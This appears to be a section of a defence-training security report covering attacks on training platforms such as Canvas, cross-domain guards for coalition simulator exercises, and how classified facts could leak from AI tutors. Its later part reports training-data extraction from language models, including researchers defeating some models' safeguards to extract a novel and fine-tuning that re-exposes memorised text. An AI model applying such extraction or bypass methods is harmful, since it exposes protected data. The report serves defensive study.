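The largest recent case is in civilian education. Canvas is a platform that schools and universities use for coursework, exams and marks. Its maker, Instructure, said that intruders got in on 29 April 2026. They stole names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages, according to National Law Review's *ShinyHunters Hit Instructure + Downs Canvas Learning Management System* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the criminal group ShinyHunters put a ransom demand on the login page and threatened to leak data on 275 million people. Instructure took the platform offline during final exams, and some colleges had to postpone them.

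The table sorts the publicly reported attacks on training and education by what the attackers did. It leaves out the Cloud One breach because none of the reports connects it to a training system.

| Attack | Theft | Disruption | Deliberate corruption of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache simulator, 2012 | Simulator software | None reported | None reported |
| UK Defence Academy, 2021 | None reported | Staff had to rebuild the network, though teaching continued | None reported |
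| South Korean war-game company, 2022–23 | Staff's personal data | None reported | None reported |
| Canvas, 2026 | Students' and teachers' data | Outage during exams | None reported |

Three of the four attacks involved theft and two involved disruption. None is known to have caused anyone to learn something false, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker altering a military training system to teach something false.

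The attack on Canvas came closest in method to tampering with teaching material. Field Effect, a security company, explains that a flaw let the attackers alter login pages centrally, across hundreds of institutions. They used it to display an obvious ransom note. The same kind of access to quizzes or marks would have been far more dangerous, but less useful to a gang that wanted its victims to notice the attack and pay.

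General lists of poisoning incidents do not provide evidence of attacks on training systems. Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases: the chatbot Tay, tampering with Wikipedia and an image dataset, a pro-Russian network of websites, and a model for choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None involves a training system, and the warfarin case was a research study.

### Rare attacks or poor detection

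A count of zero public cases could mean that nobody corrupts training systems, or that nobody finds out. The strength of this evidence depends on the chance that a real case would become public. If that chance were 50%, there would be only a 3% chance that five cases all stayed hidden (0.5⁵). If it were 5%, there would be a 36% chance that even 20 cases all stayed hidden (0.95²⁰). These figures assume that cases come to light independently. They understate the chance that all stay hidden if one discovery prompts a search for others, as it probably would.

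Some of the evidence favours the lower figure. Ransom notes and outages are easy to notice, so public lists will overrepresent them and underrepresent quiet changes. Armed forces have reasons to keep a successful attack secret, and the training experts in Pennings and colleagues' study agreed that organisations rarely measure what their training achieves. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the Pentagon is paying for tools that detect fake images and audio while neglecting poisoned models, and that it is unclear whether the department has already encountered poisoning in its own systems. fast16 took about 21 years to explain, and with the same delay the public would not learn about a simulator corrupted today until 2047.

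There are also good reasons to think such attacks are rare. Theft and extortion benefit attackers sooner and require less knowledge of the victim's work. The hackers who broke into the South Korean company could watch a war-game supplier at work, but the police reported only that they used this access to collect information and reach more people.

For AI tutors and AI opponents, the more convincing explanation for the absence of cases is that attacks are rare, because most of these systems are recent trials with few students and would have offered an attacker very little until now. The absence of cases is much weaker evidence that attacks are rare on the large simulators that air forces have used for decades, where an attacker has had time and a reason to try. It is also weak evidence about the risk to AI systems once whole services depend on them.

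### What access each attacker would need

| Attacker | Access at the start | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Only what is public | A way in, then the ability to change files |
| Exercise partner | The shared exercise network | False data that looks normal to the other participants |
| Insider | The files and programs that the job requires | Colleagues who don't check the change |
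| Supplier | Its own simulator, model or data | A change that passes the customer's tests |

Outsiders have the most barriers to get past. The hackers in South Korea needed about nine months to get malware into the company, and the military network still stopped them. Hershkovitz points out that an outsider can avoid breaking in by leaving false material where AI developers are likely to collect it. But the outsider can't choose which models will be trained on it, so this is an unreliable way to target one squadron.

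An exercise partner can send false messages without breaking into anything, but only during the exercise, and it normally has no access to the tutor or the archive of graded flights. An allied government that sent false messages would also risk a great deal for little gain. It has more reason to record the exercise secretly. An enemy has reason to break into the systems of the partner with the weakest security.

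Conti thinks a compromised engineer would give an attacker the best chance of success, though he also calls this the most difficult and riskiest method. An engineer or instructor knows which figures matter and which ones nobody checks. Hershkovitz distinguishes employees with a grievance, who tend to cause obvious damage, from those whom a foreign service has recruited to plant something subtle. An employee with a grievance would probably ruin the squadron's scoring model within a day, while a recruited one might add 50 plausible flights to its archive. No insider is known to have taken part in any of the four attacks in the table.

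Suppliers have an insider's knowledge and much wider reach, because one altered update can go to every customer. A company would ruin itself by sabotaging its own product, so the more realistic danger is a spy on its staff or an intruder in its network. Intruders went through a supplier to target both the Apache simulator and the South Korean exercises. A squadron that can examine only one of these routes should therefore start with its suppliers, and ask each one who can change the software and who reviews those changes before delivery.

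## Keeping classification levels apart in a shared exercise

An access token can stop a weather program from reading radar settings it doesn't need, but it doesn't help when partners need data for the fight that they aren't allowed to know. Suppose the range of a squadron's missile is secret, and an allied squadron joins the exercise over the network. If the first squadron's pilots fire only from distances the allies already know about, they practise tactics they would never use in a war. If they use the full range, the allies can see it on their screens.

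The US Air Force rejected the first option for its own simulators. Chapman and Valle explain that a fighter's tactics often depend on its classified capabilities, so crews who hid them would have to learn a "dumbed-down" way of fighting.

The second option reveals more in a simulator than it would in the air, where allies see only what their eyes and sensors pick up. Roza, Lemmers and colleagues point out in *Cross Domain Security in Airpower Mission Training through Distributed Simulation* (2020) that simulators exchange exact data about positions, sensors and weapons because their models need it. Staff can also repeat the same fight many times, which gives an observer a large sample to analyse.

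### Separate networks, guards and multilevel security

A closed network approved for the exercise's most secret data needs no filter if everyone on it is allowed to see all the data. But Roza and colleagues, most of them at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, note that raising a simulator to a higher classification is expensive and makes it unavailable for less secret work. Allies can rarely take this approach, because each country protects its own data under its own rules.

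Armed forces can also keep a separate network for each classification level, with no connection between them. Staff then carry files across on portable drives, which works for sharing a manual but is too slow for a simulated dogfight.

A cross-domain solution connects networks at different classification levels through a guard that filters the data passing between them. Each simulator stays at its own level, and only the guard and its staff have to handle data from more than one. The technology is well established. *A Survey of Cross Domain Solutions for Distributed Mission Training* (Ross, Oliver and Ryan) reports that the US Navy's general-purpose guard, Radiant Mercury, had more than 800 installations by 2018.

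Multilevel security keeps data of several classifications in one system and shows each user only what that user is allowed to see. Roza and colleagues write that armed forces almost always choose separate networks instead, because multilevel systems are complex and expensive to get approved.

### Block, guise or pass

A guard normally blocks everything except what its rules allow. It can pass a message unchanged or alter part of it, which specialists call *guising*. When one of the squadron's jets reports its state, for example, the guard might pass the position and speed but replace the exact model with "American fighter". It might block the jet's radar messages completely.

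Guising can be as simple as rounding a number. Roza and colleagues also describe running a second, less secret model of the same equipment and sending its output to the partners instead.

Deciding what to hide is harder than programming the guard. Official guides list an aircraft's classified capabilities, but a DIS message has no field for a missile's secret range. Chapman and Valle describe working groups of pilots, simulation experts and security specialists who look for indicators, the data or behaviour that could reveal a secret. For a missile's range, these would include the launch, the flight and the explosion. The group usually gives each indicator several protections, so that an observer who gets past one still lacks part of the evidence.

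### The US Air Force's training network

The number of events on Distributed Mission Operations, the network that Chapman and Valle worked on, grew from 349 in 2004 to 2,251 in 2011. By then, most events crossed between classification levels. Many were short sessions that joined a "shooter" to a "sensor", such as F-22 pilots and the crew of an E-3 radar aircraft. Different aircraft tend to involve different classified information, so these sessions usually needed a guard. Organisers often ran the largest exercises at the lowest common level instead.

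Djahandari, Archer and Danner (2009), in *Cross Domain Solution Challenges Transitioning From Concept to Operations*, describe how the guard came into service at five sites with three sets of rules. Engineers tested it in four stages:

1. They checked the equipment without any classified data.
2. They ran the secret rules on recorded data in a laboratory.
3. They held live events in which a site with high-side access played the low side, so a leak would reach nobody who wasn't allowed to see the data.
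4. They repeated the events with a real low-side site.

In the third stage, the stand-in crews reported that they needed more information to train well. The guard was withholding it because its rules were broader than security required. The crews could discuss the problem because they had access to both sides, whereas an ordinary low-side crew might never have known what was missing.

The guard couldn't check what people said over the simulated radio, so organisers briefed crews before each event on what not to say or do. Joint debriefs had to take place at the lowest common level, after high-side sites had swapped the drives in their simulators. A pilot who had won with a secret capability therefore couldn't tell the partners how. Djahandari and colleagues called this an unsolved problem in 2009.

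The network has since grown to more than 122 sites. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Advanced Training and Simulation Review*, published in 2025, reports 4,745 events in a year and describes a four-day exercise that trained 219 people in 103 cockpits and other stations at 42 sites. According to the 505th Command and Control Wing's *MQ-9 aircrews integrate with combat air forces through DMO virtual capabilities*, exercises routinely include allied air forces. These figures show that crews use the network heavily, but they do not measure how the filters affect what crews learn.

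### How each kind of rule changes the lesson

Chapman and Valle divide the rules into those that software applies and those that depend on people. Of the rules that depend on people, the most damaging is a ban on some action or technique, because it directly limits what high-side crews can practise. Restricting information to the high side usually does less harm, because both sides can still do their jobs and the low side loses something only if it would have observed that information in a real fight.

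A third human rule requires simulator makers to certify that their software behaves in the way the guard was designed to handle. Certification does not itself affect training, but the other rules depend on it. If an update changed how a simulator describes a missile, for instance, a rule written for the old description might not match the new one.

The software rules block content, guise it (replace it with a substitute) or guise an interaction. Blocking usually removes something from the low side's battle but leaves the high side's intact. Content guising works only if low-side crews respond to the substitute as they would to the original. Chapman and Valle warn that designers aim for this but can't be certain of it.

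Interaction guising shows low-side crews a different kind of event from the one that happened, for example a missile strike instead of a long-range gun hit. They may then take the wrong evasive action. This can also spoil the training of the high-side crews fighting beside them, who will be practising with partners who behave unrealistically.

### Deciding field by field

Attribute-based access control grants or denies each request based on the properties of the user, the data and the circumstances. *Enabling Effective Training with Mission Partners using Resilient Multilevel Architectures* (Lewis, Pineda and Ferguson, 2024), written by employees of the American defence contractor SAIC, describes how the company used this method in demonstrations of multinational training in 2022 and 2023. One network held the American forces and the simulated enemy, and another held the partner forces. A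 data platform called Koverse controlled what the partners received.

SAIC's engineers labeled each field of each DIS message with the lowest classification level needed to see it, any release restrictions and the other fields that affected it, among other things. The platform compared these labels with the user's clearance, nationality and job. An ordinary firewall can only pass or block a whole message, so hiding one secret field means blocking the rest too.

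The labels have to reflect earlier events. An explosion may reveal nothing on its own but a great deal once someone can link it to a particular aircraft. The platform therefore tracked which aircraft had caused which events. It blocked any unknown aircraft until the software had identified it and assigned its labels.

All this added an average delay of less than 10 milliseconds. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in that time, which would hardly matter at missile range. Lewis and colleagues don't give the longest delay, which would matter more to a pilot than the average. Tests of a different guard, SimShield, also suggest that speed is no longer the main obstacle. Ross and colleagues, who work for Australia's defence science agency, cite a maximum delay of 2.5 milliseconds through SimShield, compared with up to 37 milliseconds for the American long-distance network around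 it. In an experiment published in 1998, encrypting and decrypting each sensitive message took 1.2 seconds.

### One F-15C shot on two networks

Suppose an American F-15C shoots down an enemy fighter while allied pilots fly nearby. Under the rules SAIC used, the two networks would carry different accounts of the shot.

| Event | American network | Partner network |
|---|---|---|
| The F-15C tracks the enemy | The radar signal and its target | The F-15C and perhaps other signals from it, but not the tracking |
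| It fires | A launch | Nothing |
| The missile flies | The missile's position | Nothing |
| The missile explodes | An explosion linked to the F-15C | An explosion with no owner |
| The enemy is hit | Damage with a known cause | The same damage with no visible cause |

Hiding the radar's target makes little difference to the allied pilots, since they wouldn't normally know exactly what another aircraft was tracking. Hiding the missile is less realistic. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the partners never see it, even if their real equipment could detect it. The allied pilots therefore get no practice at recognising a friendly missile in flight.

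Hiding the American missile could also teach allied pilots to fire from too far away, the same bad habit a saboteur could cause by changing their missile's range in the simulator. Suppose a pilot takes such a shot at the same enemy, and the hidden missile destroys the target at about the moment the pilot expects a hit. The pilot may conclude that the long shot worked. An automatic scorer that credits nearby shooters with a destroyed target would also count it as a hit, and a tutor relying on its scores might then recommend more long shots. A scorer that followed the pilot's own missile would record a miss.

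Lewis and colleagues warn that such filtering creates two conflicting versions of an exercise. Adding more guards can leave nobody with a complete picture, not even people cleared to see one. In an example from Chapman and Valle, one group is cleared for secret A and another for both A and B. The first group's guard removes A before its data enters the shared network, so the second group never receives it.

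Conflicting accounts also make attacks harder to spot. Once crews learn that explosions without missiles are normal, they have less reason to report a false explosion sent by an intruder.

### What independent tests add

SAIC was reporting on its own work, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of the system. Lewis and colleagues call the training environments successful, but the only performance figure they give is the delay. They don't measure what pilots learned or report any attempt by partners to work out the hidden facts. The demonstration had only two groups of users, American and NATO, although the engineers included labels for finer distinctions.

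The Dutch experiment by Roza and colleagues gives some independent support for the basic method. They used a simpler filter to hide missiles fired by simulated F-35s while leaving the explosions visible. A small group of Dutch air force personnel and simulation experts watched the trials, and some flew an F-35 or an opposing F-16. The participants noticed no delay. They spotted some inconsistencies easily, found others with effort and missed others, depending on the pilot's workload and location. This was an early laboratory trial with an invented scenario, and the findings came from a group discussion rather than a comparison of pilots' performance.

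Several participants thought the inconsistencies might be acceptable. Those with combat experience argued that war is never a fair fight and that pilots should learn to cope with surprises from allies as well as enemies. This is a good argument for hiding something that would also be hidden in combat, but a weaker one for removing a missile that the pilot's real sensors would detect, because the pilot then learns to cope with a problem that only the simulator creates.

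### Working out a secret from its effects

Filtering works best when a secret has no visible effect. In a 2002 study for the Air Force, *Multilevel Security Feasibility in the M&S Training Environment*, Danner, Muckenhirn and colleagues considered three ways to protect five kinds of secret. The table gives their judgements, which rest on engineering analysis rather than trials.

| Secret | Not using it | Filtering messages | Disguising it |
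|---|---|---|---|
| A gun with a very long range | Pilots can't practise long shots | Leaves hits without a cause | Could pass for a short-range missile |
| A new type of sensor | Crews lose its information | Works if only its users receive the data | Could pass for better ordinary sensors |
| A link that shares targets between aircraft | Severe loss of awareness | Works well | Difficult to make believable |
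| A radar that targets can't detect | Pilots lose the advantage of surprise | Depends on how the simulator models radar | Very difficult |
| Exceptional climbing and turning | Pilots must fly below their best | Useless | Same as flying below their best |

SAIC's F-15C rules accept the problem in the first row, since the partners see a hit without a cause.

The last row is the hardest case because every simulator needs to know where the other aircraft are. Suppose a jet flying at 250 metres per second can turn 15 degrees each second, and the guard makes it appear to turn only 10. After six seconds, the jet has turned 90 degrees but appears to have turned 60, and its displayed position is about 370 metres from its true position in the simulation. An ally who fired a gun at the displayed jet would miss, so the guard cannot hide the true turn rate without making the dogfight unrealistic.

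An observer who cannot see a missile may still be able to work out its performance. Roza and colleagues point out that a pilot may habitually turn away after firing. An observer who compares many such turns with the later explosions and the targets' positions could estimate the missile's effective range. A single shot could also reveal its average speed. If the pilot turned immediately after the launch and the explosion followed 30 seconds later at a point 30 kilometres away, the missile averaged about 1,000 metres per second.

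A single shot rarely reveals a weapon's maximum range. If one shot in 100 comes close, an observer has a 26% chance of seeing at least one such shot among 30, but a 99% chance among 500. Valle and Djahandari (2010) similarly write in *Implications of Interoperating with Non-Hierarchical Security Domains* that a few dozen shots in a day are harmless but the records of hundreds of events could expose a weapon's performance. A guard's rule treats every shot alike, so it can't allow the first few dozen and then block later ones.

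Their remedy is to delete recordings after a set time or forbid people to analyse them. This conflicts with the need to keep logs for tracing false messages. One compromise would be to store the full recordings on the high side and give partners only short extracts, but this doesn't work when both sides have secrets.

### When both sides have secrets

Two allies can each install a guard that reduces their data to what both are allowed to know. Each country writes and tests its own rules. A single guard can instead apply both countries' rules, but it has to sit at a third site with staff cleared to see both countries' secrets. Valle and Djahandari note that sending all traffic through that site could add delay.

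With a shared guard, neither side can know all the rules. A crew that sees something strange can't tell whether it is a fault or the guard working as intended, so only staff with access to both sides can investigate. They would also be the only people well placed to recognise an attack disguised as filtering.

Even the choice of scenario can reveal a secret. Valle and Djahandari illustrate this with an example from *Star Trek* instead of real weapons. If the *Enterprise* can secretly detect Romulan ships from far away, its crew will reveal this by reacting to them. Telling partners not to include Romulans would reveal it too. A neutral organiser who knows both sides' secrets therefore has to design the scenario, and each side must describe its needs vaguely enough not to give clues. In a real exercise, the pilots' own instructors would lose some control over what the pilots practise.

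### Finer rules or one-way hardware

A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. If it runs from the low side to the high side, no software error or stolen password can make it send secrets back, so it is a good choice for bringing weather or civilian air traffic data into a secret exercise. It can't support a shared combat exercise by itself, because the low-side pilots would never see the high-side aircraft. Roza and colleagues therefore consider only two-way connections effective for joint air training.

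Hardware can also filter simple content quickly. Ross and colleagues describe an Australian prototype that blanked fields in radar messages with a delay of about 50 microseconds. It could do the same for radio, laser-designator and identification messages. But the messages that would reveal the F-15C's missile are those about positions, shots and explosions, and the prototype's designers acknowledged that blanking fields in them would spoil the exercise.

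Finer rules preserve more of the fight and can give each partner a different view, but they require many decisions. Six message types with 20 fields each, shared among five groups of users, involve 600 choices before anyone considers how the fields affect each other. A mistake can leak a secret or remove something a pilot needs to see. A platform that stores all the data together is also a more valuable target than a guard that only passes it on.

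Lewis and colleagues criticise conventional guards because their rules are part of a formal security approval and so are slow to change. Field labels may have the same problem, since the officials who approve a guard's rules would presumably want to approve changes to the labels too.

Roza and colleagues describe a gateway that combines the two approaches, with separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, each with a filter and a diode. On the outgoing path, the filter removes secrets before the data reaches the diode, and the diode stops anyone on the shared network from using that path to reach the filter. Incoming data passes through the diode first, and the filter then checks it for malicious content. That filter might also look for probing, in which someone sends chosen simulated signals to see how a secret aircraft responds. The diodes protect the filters from tampering, but they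 can't correct a badly written filter rule.

For the squadron's regular exercises with one ally, this kind of gateway with a short list of rules is probably the best choice. Labelling every field would be worth the effort if several partners with different permissions often trained together. If the secret is how tightly the jet turns, the squadron should practise those fights on its own network. Before using either system, it should ask pilots cleared to see both sides to fly on the low side, then compare what they learned with what really happened.

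## Classified material inside AI tutors and language models

SAIC's engineers could label each field of a simulator's messages because they knew what each field contained. Nobody can label a language model's parameters this way. If engineers trained the squadron's tutor on a Secret manual, training would store the missile's range through slight changes to a great many of the model's billions of parameters, each of which also affects answers about other things.

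A much simpler model that stores only the average range of three missiles has the same problem. If two have published ranges of 20 and 28 kilometres and the third has a secret range of 30, the model stores 26. An official could not mark or delete the secret range within that number, but anyone who knows the two published ranges can work it out from the average, since 3 × 26 − 20 − 28 = 30. A database would store the secret range separately, so staff could show it to one user and hide it from another.

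Extracting a secret from a language model is far less certain than this calculation, so the risk depends on how much of its training data a model reproduces.

### Memorisation and extraction

A model has *memorised* a piece of training data if its weights hold that data in some form. *Extraction* means getting the model to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that some memorised data can't be extracted, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised the data. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter one could be a common phrase or something the model copied from the question.

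In the standard test of memorisation, a researcher gives the model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly. Models usually don't. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences they learn from. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested two open models and reports that Comma reproduced the true continuation in 2.15% of attempts and OLMo 3 in 1.28%.

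Those averages understate the effect of repetition. Comma reproduced 0.9% of the passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% of those that occurred ten or more times. Only 26 of the 1,000 passages occurred that often, but they accounted for nearly 60% of the successful extractions.

The web contains many copies of famous books, and some commercial models can reproduce them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the first *Harry Potter* novel from four models on sale in 2025. The table shows the share of the book that each model reproduced almost word for word in a single run.

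| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to defeat its safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The table shows some of the most successful runs. Most of the experiments on books still in copyright yielded 10% or less, and the settings differed between models, so the results don't rank the models by safety.

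*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher and more disputed figure. It found that commercial models fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into prose reproduced up to 85–90% of books left out of the fine-tuning. Cooper, who also worked on the *Harry Potter* experiment, objects that the study counted matches as short as five words and that the summaries may have given away some of the wording. The match length makes a large difference. When the models had been fine-tuned on a different author's books, only 5.6% of the matched text lay in runs of 50 words or more, which comes to roughly 3% of an average book. In the strongest single result, however, such runs covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

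The same experiments suggest that training a tutor on secrets and then teaching it to refuse questions about them would protect those secrets poorly if anyone could copy the tutor's weights. Meta released its Llama 3.1 405B model both before and after the stage of training that teaches a model to behave as an assistant. Memorised text was easy to extract from the earlier version and almost impossible to extract from the later one. After Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned the later version on Haruki Murakami's novels, most of the text could be extracted again. Cooper disputes their percentages but agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier.

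### Short secrets such as a missile's range

Most of these tests would miss the squadron's secret, because "30 kilometres" is much shorter than 50 tokens. The closest evidence comes from Noor, Lyu and Jiang's *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times, among 75,000 ordinary examples. They then gave each fine-tuned model the text preceding an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number.

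After ordinary fine-tuning, two of the four models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, leaked at least half of the values that had appeared 10 times. Gemma-3-1B reached that level only for values that had appeared 50 times. VaultGemma-1B, which was originally trained with a privacy method, never reached it.

An AI tutor's documents repeat the most important facts. A missile's range might appear in the tactics manual, the weapons handbook and dozens of graded debriefs, and that repetition would make it one of the facts most likely to leak. These models had only 1 or 2 billion parameters, and earlier research found that larger models memorise more.

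A spy who was told "30 kilometres" still couldn't be sure the figure came from the secret manual, because a model that had never seen the manual could guess it. Researchers distrust short matches for the same reason, though a phone number is almost impossible to guess. The answer would be more convincing if the tutor gave it consistently and the same base model, without the squadron's fine-tuning, gave a different one.

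### No one reads above their clearance

In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote down rules for computers that hold data of several classifications. Mannix (2020), in *Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?*, a master's thesis on such systems, begins its review of the research with their model. Its two main rules are:

1. A person or program may read only data at or below its own level.
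2. A program working at one level may write only to places at that level or above.

The first rule stops a pilot with no clearance from opening a Secret file. The second stops a program with access to the file from copying it somewhere the pilot can read it.

A training program reads documents and writes weights. If it reads one Secret document, it is working at Secret, so by the second rule it may store the weights only at Secret or above. A user who questions the model reads output computed from those weights, so by the first rule that user needs a Secret clearance. A model's level is therefore the highest level of anything in its training data, even if only one page in a million is at that level.

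Release restrictions and need-to-know accumulate in the same way. If 20 of a squadron's 40 pilots were allowed to see material on a new sensor and 15 were allowed to see material on a new missile, with 5 on both lists, only those 5 could use a model trained on both. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, on what would happen if everyone could use such a model. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," he said, because an analyst who works on Iraq could ask for the names of agents in Asia.

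The sensible default is to treat the whole model as Secret if it was trained on Secret documents, and an official who wants to release it at a lower level should have to justify the exception. Most documents leave nothing in a model that anyone has managed to extract, but nobody can list which facts a model has kept. Armed forces can let cleared instructors give unclassified lectures because an instructor knows which facts are secret and can go to prison for revealing them.

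Under the same rule, an AI opponent built from Secret intelligence is also Secret, and an exchange pilot who fights it sees its output. Applied strictly, the rule would keep the pilot out of the simulator. In practice, an official has to decide how much the opponent's manoeuvres reveal about that intelligence, and may prefer to have a second opponent built from data that the pilot's country is allowed to have.

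### Differential privacy

Engineers can also try to stop the model from learning secrets too precisely. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise during model training, so that the result hardly depends on any one record. The formal requirement is:

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ**

D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and M is the training process, including its noise. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that answer "30 kilometres". ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds, and smaller values give more protection. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The formula must also hold when D and D′ are swapped.

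Suppose a squadron publishes whether each pilot passed a test, but a program first flips each result with a probability of 1/3. A real fail then appears as a fail 2/3 of the time, and a real pass appears as a fail 1/3 of the time. A published fail is therefore twice as likely if the pilot failed than if the pilot passed, so e^ε is 2, ε is about 0.69 and δ is zero. If an outsider thought there was a 50% chance that a certain pilot had failed, seeing "fail" beside the pilot's name should raise that estimate only to 67%.

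Suppose the same result appears in ten reports, and the program decides separately whether to flip each copy. If the pilot really failed, about seven of the ten will show a fail. Seven fails and three passes are 2⁷ / 2³ = 16 times as likely for a pilot who failed as for one who passed, so the outsider's estimate rises to 94%. The result itself therefore has very little protection, even though the formula's guarantee still holds for each record. With k copies, the limit on the change in the odds grows from e^ε to e^(kε), which here is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

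For language models, engineers usually limit how far each example can move the weights and then add noise to every update. Noor and colleagues used this method with ε set to 5 and recovered no values from any of the four models, not even those that had appeared 50 times. When each example's influence was limited but no noise was added, three of the models still revealed at least half of the values in one of the groups, although two of them required more repetitions than before.

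The result is encouraging, but the formula doesn't explain it. At ε = 5, the formula allows one record to change the odds by a factor of about 148, enough to take an outsider from 50% to 99% certain. For 50 copies, it guarantees practically nothing. The noise stopped the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried, but a better attack might succeed. The noise also made the models less accurate, some more than others.

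A more basic problem is that a tutor has to teach the missile's range, and noise strong enough to hide the range from a spy would also hide it from the pilots. The squadron could treat all the documents that mention the missile as a single record, but someone would have to find them all, and the model would then learn little about the missile. Differential privacy is better suited to learner records, because a tutor can learn that pilots often fire too early without memorizing that a named pilot did so on a particular day.

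### One question through three designs

Suppose a student pilot cleared only for unclassified material asks the tutor for the range of the squadron's missile against an approaching jet. A public brochure gives the range as more than 20 kilometres, while the Secret manual gives it as 30. The squadron could build its tutor in three ways.

With **one model per level**, the student's account works only on the unclassified network, where the tutor was trained on the brochure and other open material. The answer there is "more than 20 kilometres". Rephrasing the question doesn't reveal the Secret figure, because that model was never trained on it. An instructor who asks the same question on the Secret network gets 30 kilometres. The drawback is the number of models to train, test and update. Two levels are manageable, but five separate restricted subjects would give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations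 of access.

With **a shared model and separately controlled add-on weights**, engineers leave the base model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights for each classification level. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 add-on needs 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many. When the student logs in, the server attaches only the unclassified add-on, and the model again answers "more than 20 kilometres". When the instructor logs in, the server attaches the Secret add-on.

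Add-on weights need the same protection as any other Secret file. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that add-ons memorised much less than fully fine-tuned models did and copied almost no text. But Noor and colleagues, who also used LoRA, recovered half of the repeated values from some of their models. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites an attack that judged whether a given text had been in an add-on's training data and scored about 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. The server that swaps the add-ons also handles both classification levels, which makes it the kind of multilevel system that armed forces find slow and expensive to approve.

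With **retrieval that respects clearances**, the model is not trained on secrets. A program checks the student's access rights, then searches only the passages the student may read. It passes the brochure to the model, which answers "more than 20 kilometres". When the instructor asks, the search also includes the Secret manual.

The check has to happen before the model receives any text. If the program gave the model both passages and instructed it to keep one from the student, secrecy would depend on the model following that instruction. The library's search index needs the same protection as the library's most highly classified passage, because the index's numbers are computed from the text. The model has to run on computers approved for Secret data, because it receives Secret passages when the instructor asks a question. German explains that such systems often delete questions and answers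 at the end of each session, so that nothing carries over to the next user. That conflicts with keeping a log of which passages the tutor used, which the squadron would need after finding a false document. Storing the log at the Secret level, where the tutor can't access it, would keep the record without carrying anything over to the next user.

| | One model per level | Shared model with add-ons | Retrieval |
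|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake that would show the student "30 kilometres" | A Secret page in the unclassified training data | The server attaches the wrong add-on | A passage with the wrong label, or a stored answer |
| Work needed if the range changes to 32 | Retrain the Secret model | Retrain the Secret add-on | Replace a document |
| Work needed to bar an instructor from one subject | Build a model without it | Build an add-on without it | Change the instructor's permissions |

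Retrieval is the best choice for facts such as the missile's range, mainly because staff can correct a mistake in minutes, whereas the squadron has to withdraw a model if a Secret page gets into its training data. However, retrieval leaves the tutor exposed to false documents, and it is less suited to skills that no passage spells out, such as judging whether a whole fight went well. If a grader needs Secret material to make that judgment, the model itself would have to be classified Secret.

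There is little evidence that it works in practice. German's account comes largely from companies that sell these systems and includes no test of how often the systems show a user the wrong document. The squadron could run its own test by logging in as a student and asking about every critical figure in several ways.

### When harmless facts become secret together

All three designs check documents or datasets one at a time, but some information is secret only when combined, so American rules allow *classification by compilation*.

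Suppose a squadron needs 16 of its 24 pilots to pass a night-interception test before it can deploy. Its learner records show that 11 have passed and that about two more pass each week, so the squadron will probably be ready in three weeks. No document states that date, so there is none for a guard or a permissions check to block.

Trainees' mistakes can reveal as much as their passes. If most of the squadron turns the wrong way against the same kind of attack, an enemy who obtained the training record could learn which attack to use. Trainees' questions are even more revealing, because they show what people expect to need. If pilots normally ask the tutor about a certain country's radars twice a week, and one week they ask 60 times, somebody has probably told them where they are going. The increase could reveal this even if every question concerned published facts.

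A language model makes this kind of compilation much easier. Before, someone had to collect hundreds of marks and notice the pattern. Now a user with access to the records can ask for a summary, and a retrieval system that checks each item separately will approve every one. Limits on the number of records a user can search would slow one curious person, but not several people who share what they find.

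The squadron should therefore classify the whole store of learner records higher than any single entry and let instructors open only their own students' records. It should also delete old questions, or at least separate them from names and dates. These restrictions make teaching harder, because an adaptive tutor needs each learner's history and a course designer needs to know which lessons most pilots fail, which is the pattern that has to stay secret.

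AI might help officials recognise such combinations. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon launched a pilot programme in October 2026 to use AI in its classification processes. But an AI system that searched for dangerous combinations across many files would need access to all of them, and would become one of the best places to steal them from.

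### What American forces do now

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an *Impact Level* based on the data they may hold. The *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, defines four levels. Level 2 is for information approved for public release, and Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. DoD's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) keeps these definitions of Levels 5 and 6.

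An Impact Level describes the computers, storage and staff behind a service but doesn't specify which users may see which documents. A tutor running at Level 6 therefore still needs one of the three designs to keep Secret subjects separate from each other.

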